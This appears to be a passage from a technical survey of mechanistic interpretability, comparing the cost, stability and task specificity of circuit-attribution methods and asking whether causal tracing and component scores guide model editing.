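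The last two rows depend heavily on the sample size. Ten removals per head is within the range of about 2 to 22 per component that Shah and colleagues used, and 100 orders is only an illustration. Both rows also assume separate scores for every prompt pair. If an average over the 100 pairs is enough, each random removal can use a different pair, and the regression needs about 10,000 runs. With one random order per pair, Shapley sampling would need about 102,000 runs, the same as activation patching, but would give only 100 noisy samples of each head's gain. Matryoshka Attribution takes so few passes partly because it produces only one ranking for the whole task.

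Using more compute did not reliably produce a better circuit. In the tests on heads and MLP blocks, breaking components one at a time had a lower average CPR than integrated gradients with ten steps, which takes about a thirtieth of the compute by this count. Attribution patching takes the least compute but ranked whole heads and MLP blocks poorly, so the extra steps of integrated gradients are worthwhile for those components. Activation patching is still the right choice for measuring the effect of replacing a particular head, which none of these circuit scores measures.

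The gap in forward passes between exact patching and the gradient methods is much wider for connections. The gradient methods need no extra passes to score them, but Sun counts 79,000 connections in Gemma-2-2B, and patching each one on 100 prompt pairs would take 7.9 million forward passes. Mueller and colleagues left out any method that needed more than a week to run, so they report no results for exact patching of connections in Gemma or Llama.

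Memory is a separate limit. Activation patching takes no derivatives, so it only needs to store the model and the saved activations. A backward pass also requires the intermediate values from the forward pass, for every layer and token. A second-order correction must store the intermediate values of the first backward pass as well. Edin and colleagues call the memory and compute requirements of higher-order methods prohibitive.

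The memory needed to learn a ranking also grows with the number of scores. The Adam optimiser stores two running averages alongside each score, so at four bytes per number each component needs 12 bytes. That is 12 kilobytes for 1,024 heads but 96 gigabytes for 8 billion individual weights, which is one reason to score weights in groups or use plain gradient descent. Uniform gradient sampling ran out of memory much sooner. It did not fit on an 80-gigabyte GPU for the larger models in the benchmark, even with one example at a time.

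## Whether scores are stable and whether they guide edits

Each circuit in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark comes from one training set, one kind of contrasting prompt and one output metric. If another reasonable choice would have produced a different circuit, a high score may reflect the experiment more than the model. Researchers have tested this by repeating an analysis with one choice changed, and by using scores to choose where to edit a model.

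### Resampling the prompts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeatedly searched for circuits in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 1B and the instruction-tuned version of the latter. The tasks were identifying indirect objects, matching verbs to subjects and choosing a later year. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The table gives averages for EAP-IG over models and tasks.

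| What changed between runs | Jaccard index | Prompts where the circuit and the full model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts redrawn from the same dataset, with replacement | 0.561 | 44% |
| New dataset of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.561 share about 72% of their connections. The rows aren't fully comparable, partly because the agreement task had no paraphrases. In theory, redrawing prompts should change average scores about as much as collecting a new dataset of the same size, so sampling noise alone doesn't explain the gap between the first two rows.

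Méloux and colleagues trace the instability to variation in scores between prompts. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of replacing a connection had a standard deviation of about half its mean across prompts. For attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging over prompts reduces this noise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean. Strong connections will therefore stay in the circuit, while those near the cut-off move in and out. The Jaccard index counts both kinds equally, and the researchers acknowledge that it could hide a stable core.

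Changing the method had larger effects. For the later-year task in the instruction-tuned Llama, EAP-IG runs with two different replacement values and two ways of combining scores (a sum and a median) produced circuits of 28 and 10 connections. These circuits shared only three connections, yet each disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of prompts. On the indirect-object task, circuits of six and nine connections shared one. That comparison is less informative because neither circuit explained much, with each disagreeing with the full model on at least 69% of prompts.

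They suggest, tentatively, that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

### Circuits with a guarantee

One team in the benchmark's competition used resampling to discard connections with unreliable signs. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, use it to prove that a circuit will survive small changes to the dataset. Their procedure works with any scoring method:

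1. Delete each prompt from the dataset independently with probability $p$.
2. Find a circuit from the prompts that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Include a component if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the circuits, exclude it if it is absent from more than that share, and otherwise abstain.

The certified circuit contains only the included components. Suppose someone now adds, removes or swaps $r$ prompts. The change can affect a run only if at least one of those prompts escapes deletion, which has a probability of $1 - p^r$. A component's selection rate can therefore fall by no more than that, and it stays above one half as long as

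$$r \le \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p}$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, their settings for image classifiers, the guarantee covers a change to one example. Covering 59 changes with the same $\tau$ means deleting about 99% of the dataset in every run, so it requires a large dataset. The guarantee only keeps a component's selection rate above one half, not above $\tau$, so a component could lose its certificate after an edit even though most runs would still select it.

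In GPT-2 small, with EAP-IG as the underlying method, certified circuits reached full accuracy on the indirect-object task with 12.9% of the model's connections, compared with 30% for ordinary EAP-IG. On the later-year task they needed 1% instead of 4%. They were 91% accurate on shifted prompts from a harder version of the indirect-object task, compared with 85% for ordinary EAP-IG. Anani and colleagues tuned $p$ and $\tau$ for each language task and reported the best setting, which favours their method. The results still suggest that many of the connections that appear in the circuits from some samples but not others are unnecessary.

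The certificate covers only the choice of prompts. A method with a systematic bias would make the same mistake on every subsample, and the procedure would certify that mistake. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers a different guarantee, that a circuit stays faithful over a continuous range of inputs and replacement values. According to Anani and colleagues, this guarantee requires exact verification, which has restricted it to small models.

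### Whether a circuit belongs to its task

A circuit could be perfectly stable because it contains components that the model needs for every task. Li and Subramani tested for this in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, a multiple-choice task about colours, and the easy and hard ARC science questions.

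For each prompt, they took the top 10% of components as that prompt's circuit. A task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of its prompts' circuits. They then set one task's circuit to zero and measured accuracy on every task. Each cell below lists EAP-IG first and RelP second.

| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6%, 78.4% | 3.9%, 4.5% |
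| Extra accuracy lost when the removed circuit is the task's own, in percentage points | 0.7, 5.4 | 29.4, 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks recurred from prompt to prompt, but removing another task's circuit hurt performance almost as much as removing the task's own. In neuron circuits, few neurons recurred, but removing those few mostly hurt performance on their own task, except on the indirect-object task, where removing them had no effect. Sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B behaved much like neurons.

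The result for heads and MLP blocks may partly reflect how destructive the removals were. If zeroing either of two circuits disables the model, accuracy falls to the same floor in both cases. Li and Subramani partly addressed this concern by removing only the components in one task's circuit that were not in another's. This usually harmed other tasks at least as much as the circuit's own task. The exception was addition, where removing the exclusive components eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

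In Llama 3.2 3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads attended mostly to the token that begins every text. Such components are stable parts of the model, but finding them in a circuit for addition reveals little about how the model adds.

The comparison between methods gives the strongest reason to doubt that a score is a property of the model, because changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. At the level of heads and MLP blocks, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56.

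Some differences between circuits appear to come from the model. Sun divided addition problems into 64 groups by the number of digits in each operand, and scored every connection in Gemma-2-2B separately for each group. The rankings fell into about five clusters, and problems with a longer first number were in a different cluster from those with a longer second number. Swapping the two lengths also changed the model's accuracy, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. A model that adds differently depending on the order of the numbers should have a different circuit for each order, and forcing both into one stable circuit would hide the difference. The evidence is only a correlation, since the two kinds of problem also place their digits at different positions.

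### Different circuits for one behaviour

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for circuits with different connections. They trained a mask over the connections in GPT-2 small to find one circuit, then trained again with a penalty for reusing its connections. During training and testing, they set every connection outside the circuit to zero.

On indirect objects, this gave two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both chose the right name every time, and they shared 96 connections, a Jaccard index of 0.041. Random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. Across nine tasks, the index for such pairs ranged from 0.041 to 0.110. In 20 searches on indirect objects, the circuits averaged 929 connections, but only 11 connections appeared in all of them. Another set of 20 searches, which differed only in their random starting points, had 20 connections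 in common, so the penalty was not the main cause of the low overlap.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has many mechanisms for the task, all active in normal operation, but their own results give reason for doubt. When they removed either of the two circuits and kept everything else, accuracy fell to about 46%, no better than guessing. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections in place, so if the second were an independent mechanism, accuracy should have been much higher. The second circuit seems to work only when nearly everything else is set to zero, so its success in isolation doesn't show that the intact model uses it.

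The smallest circuit they found raises the same doubt. Its three connections run from the input to the first MLP, from there to the values of head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. On its own, the circuit chooses the right name 86.7% of the time. But this head is one of the two that Wang and colleagues found working against the right answer in the intact model. The isolated head receives no input to its queries and keys, so it probably attends evenly to every position and lowers the logit of each name it reads. The wrong name appears twice, so its logit falls further. The circuit would then be solving the task differently from the full model.

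A lenient training objective also lets more circuits qualify, which explains part of the non-uniqueness. Chen and colleagues ran another mask-learning method on the indirect-object task with two objectives. When the circuit only had to get the answer right, the least similar pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.064. When it had to match the full model's probabilities for every token, the lowest index was 0.340.

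They also prove that, under assumptions that include local linearity, several circuits with little overlap must exist for the same behaviour. The number of possible subsets of components grows so fast with model size that the contributions of some subsets have nearly equal sums. A circuit can therefore reproduce an output even if the intact model doesn't rely on it, so claiming to have located the behaviour requires further evidence that the model does rely on that circuit.

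### Causal tracing and the best layer to edit

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which MLP layer to edit when rewriting facts in a model. Their editing method, ROME, slightly changes one layer's output matrix so that a prompt about a given subject leads to a new answer. The edits worked well, which seemed to confirm that tracing had found where the model stores facts.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing effects predict editing success for individual facts. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly, they traced the MLP layers and edited the fact at nine different layers. They measured an edit's success as the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved. At layer 6, ROME's default, stronger tracing effects were weakly associated with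 less successful edits (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was near zero.

They also used regression to predict edit success. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. These figures overstate how much more the layer matters than the tracing effect, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer they tried except the last. Most of the variance probably came from failures at that layer, which left little for the tracing effect to explain.

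This objection is weaker for their other experiments, which covered four editing methods and five kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance, leaving 41.5% unexplained, but tracing never explained more than another 3.2%. Tracing explained the most when the edit copied the conditions of causal tracing, by making the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject.

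Hase and colleagues suggest that several layers could hold a fact and that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. They don't conclude that tracing is wrong, and they credit it with helping to identify the last token of the subject as the right position to edit.

Later work mostly supports this division. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked tokens instead of generating text from left to right. Tracing and editing both pointed to the last token of the subject and to the early and middle MLP layers. The best layers for editing did not exactly match those identified by tracing, so Park and Jo chose layers by testing edits directly.

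*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) compares three ways of choosing which layer to edit. It uses a set of biographical facts and measures the edited model's accuracy on the rewritten facts.

| Layer chosen by | GPT-2 XL | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every layer for each fact | 89.0% | 93.0% |
| Trying every layer and keeping one for all facts | 82.6% | 85.4% |
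| Causal tracing | 68.9% | 68.2% |

On most of their other datasets, a single fixed layer came much closer to the best layer for each fact. They also propose a score that combines gradients for the old and new answers, and report that it leads to better layer choices than tracing does. A closed-form score can therefore guide edits, provided it accounts for the intended change.

The choice of layers can matter much less in other settings. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that edits to Gemma3 succeeded 94.8% of the time in the last three layers, 95.2% in layers chosen by causal tracing and 96.0% in layers chosen separately for each input. Its editor is a trained network, which may make the exact location less important.

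### Edits that remove components

Scores guide edits much better when the edit is itself a removal. Shah and colleagues used COAR's regression scores to choose which parts of an image classifier to set to zero. They scored every component on a few target examples, whose predictions they wanted to change, and on reference examples, whose predictions they wanted to keep. For component $i$ they computed

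$$\tau_i = \frac{\mu_i(T) - \mu_i(R)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2(T)/|T| + \sigma_i^2(R)/|R|}}$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ are the mean and variance of its scores over the targets $T$ or the references $R$. Removing the components with the lowest values should improve the target predictions, and removing those with the highest values should worsen them, with little effect on the rest.

| Purpose of the edit | Filters removed | Accuracy on the targets |
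|---|---|---|
| Forget the class "chain-link fence" | 8 of 22,720 | 66% to 20% |
| Help the worst-served group in bird photographs | 210 of 22,720 | 64% to 83% |
| Help the worst-served group in photographs of faces | 26 of 22,720 | 47% to 85% |
| Ignore a blue square planted in the training images | 25 of 2,306 | 37% to 84% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, except for a 5% drop on faces. Another experiment edited components of CLIP, a model that matches images to text, to make it less easily misled by words added to a picture. The components were chosen using artificial examples, and the edit raised accuracy on real ones from 54% to 86%, so the scores were useful beyond the images used to compute them.

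Held and Yang found similar evidence in language models, where pruning by Shapley value raised accuracy. In both studies, the edit performs the operation whose effect the score was built to predict. Shah and colleagues tested their edits only on image models, and they say that removing components is probably not the most effective way to edit a model.

### Why a removal score can miss the best place to edit

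Rewriting a fact is a different operation, as the algebra of a simple edit shows. Let $W$ be a layer's output matrix and $k$ its input on the prompt to be edited, so that the layer now writes $Wk$. An editor wants it to write $Wk + \Delta$ instead. The smallest change that achieves this is

$$W' = W + \frac{\Delta k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

On another prompt, where the layer's input is $k'$, the edit changes the layer's output by $\frac{k^\top k'}{k^\top k}\,\Delta$. A layer is good for the edit if this unwanted change is small and later layers turn $\Delta$ into the new answer. Neither condition depends on $Wk$, the layer's current contribution, which is what a removal score measures. ROME uses a refined version of this update that also accounts for typical inputs.

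Suppose one layer supplies most of the right answer, but its inputs for similar subjects overlap so much that an edit there would pass on 60% of the change to those subjects. Another layer contributes nothing to the answer, but an edit there would pass on only 10%. A perfect removal score would rank the first layer higher, even though the second is the better place to edit if later layers respond equally to changes in either.

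The same reasoning limits what a successful edit can prove. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested an earlier finding, based on classifiers trained on head activations, that 16 of the 1,024 heads in Alpaca-7B control whether the model answers truthfully. With the original edit, which adds a fixed vector to each head's output, those 16 heads worked far better than random ones. Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could for each set of heads. Random sets did about as well as the chosen one, and both came close to fine-tuning the output matrices of all the attention layers. Five of 24 randomly chosen single heads were just as effective. The 16 heads had originally done better because the edit was built from the same activations used to select them.

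### Moving the mechanism

An experiment has to change where a behaviour is located, and keep everything else the same, to separate a property of the model from a property of the method. A researcher could make several copies of one model and teach each the same invented fact by training only one MLP layer, a different one in each copy. Training would stop when all the copies gave the new answer with the same confidence. Restoring the trained layer's original weights would erase the fact, so the researcher would know where the change was.

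The researcher would then score every copy with the same prompts, contrast, metric and method. If the score reflects differences between the copies, its peak should move with the trained layer. If the peak stays in the middle layers of every copy, it comes from the method or from the route the model uses to process all facts. Repeating the test with resampled prompts and other scoring methods would show which scores move reliably.

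The same copies could settle the dispute about editing. As Wang and Veitch did, the researcher would train the best possible edit at the known layer and at randomly chosen layers, then compare the edits' success and side effects. If the edits worked equally well at all these layers, Hase and colleagues' result would be compatible with perfectly accurate localisation. Facts learned in ordinary training may be spread over many layers, so some copies should learn the invented fact in two or five layers at once.
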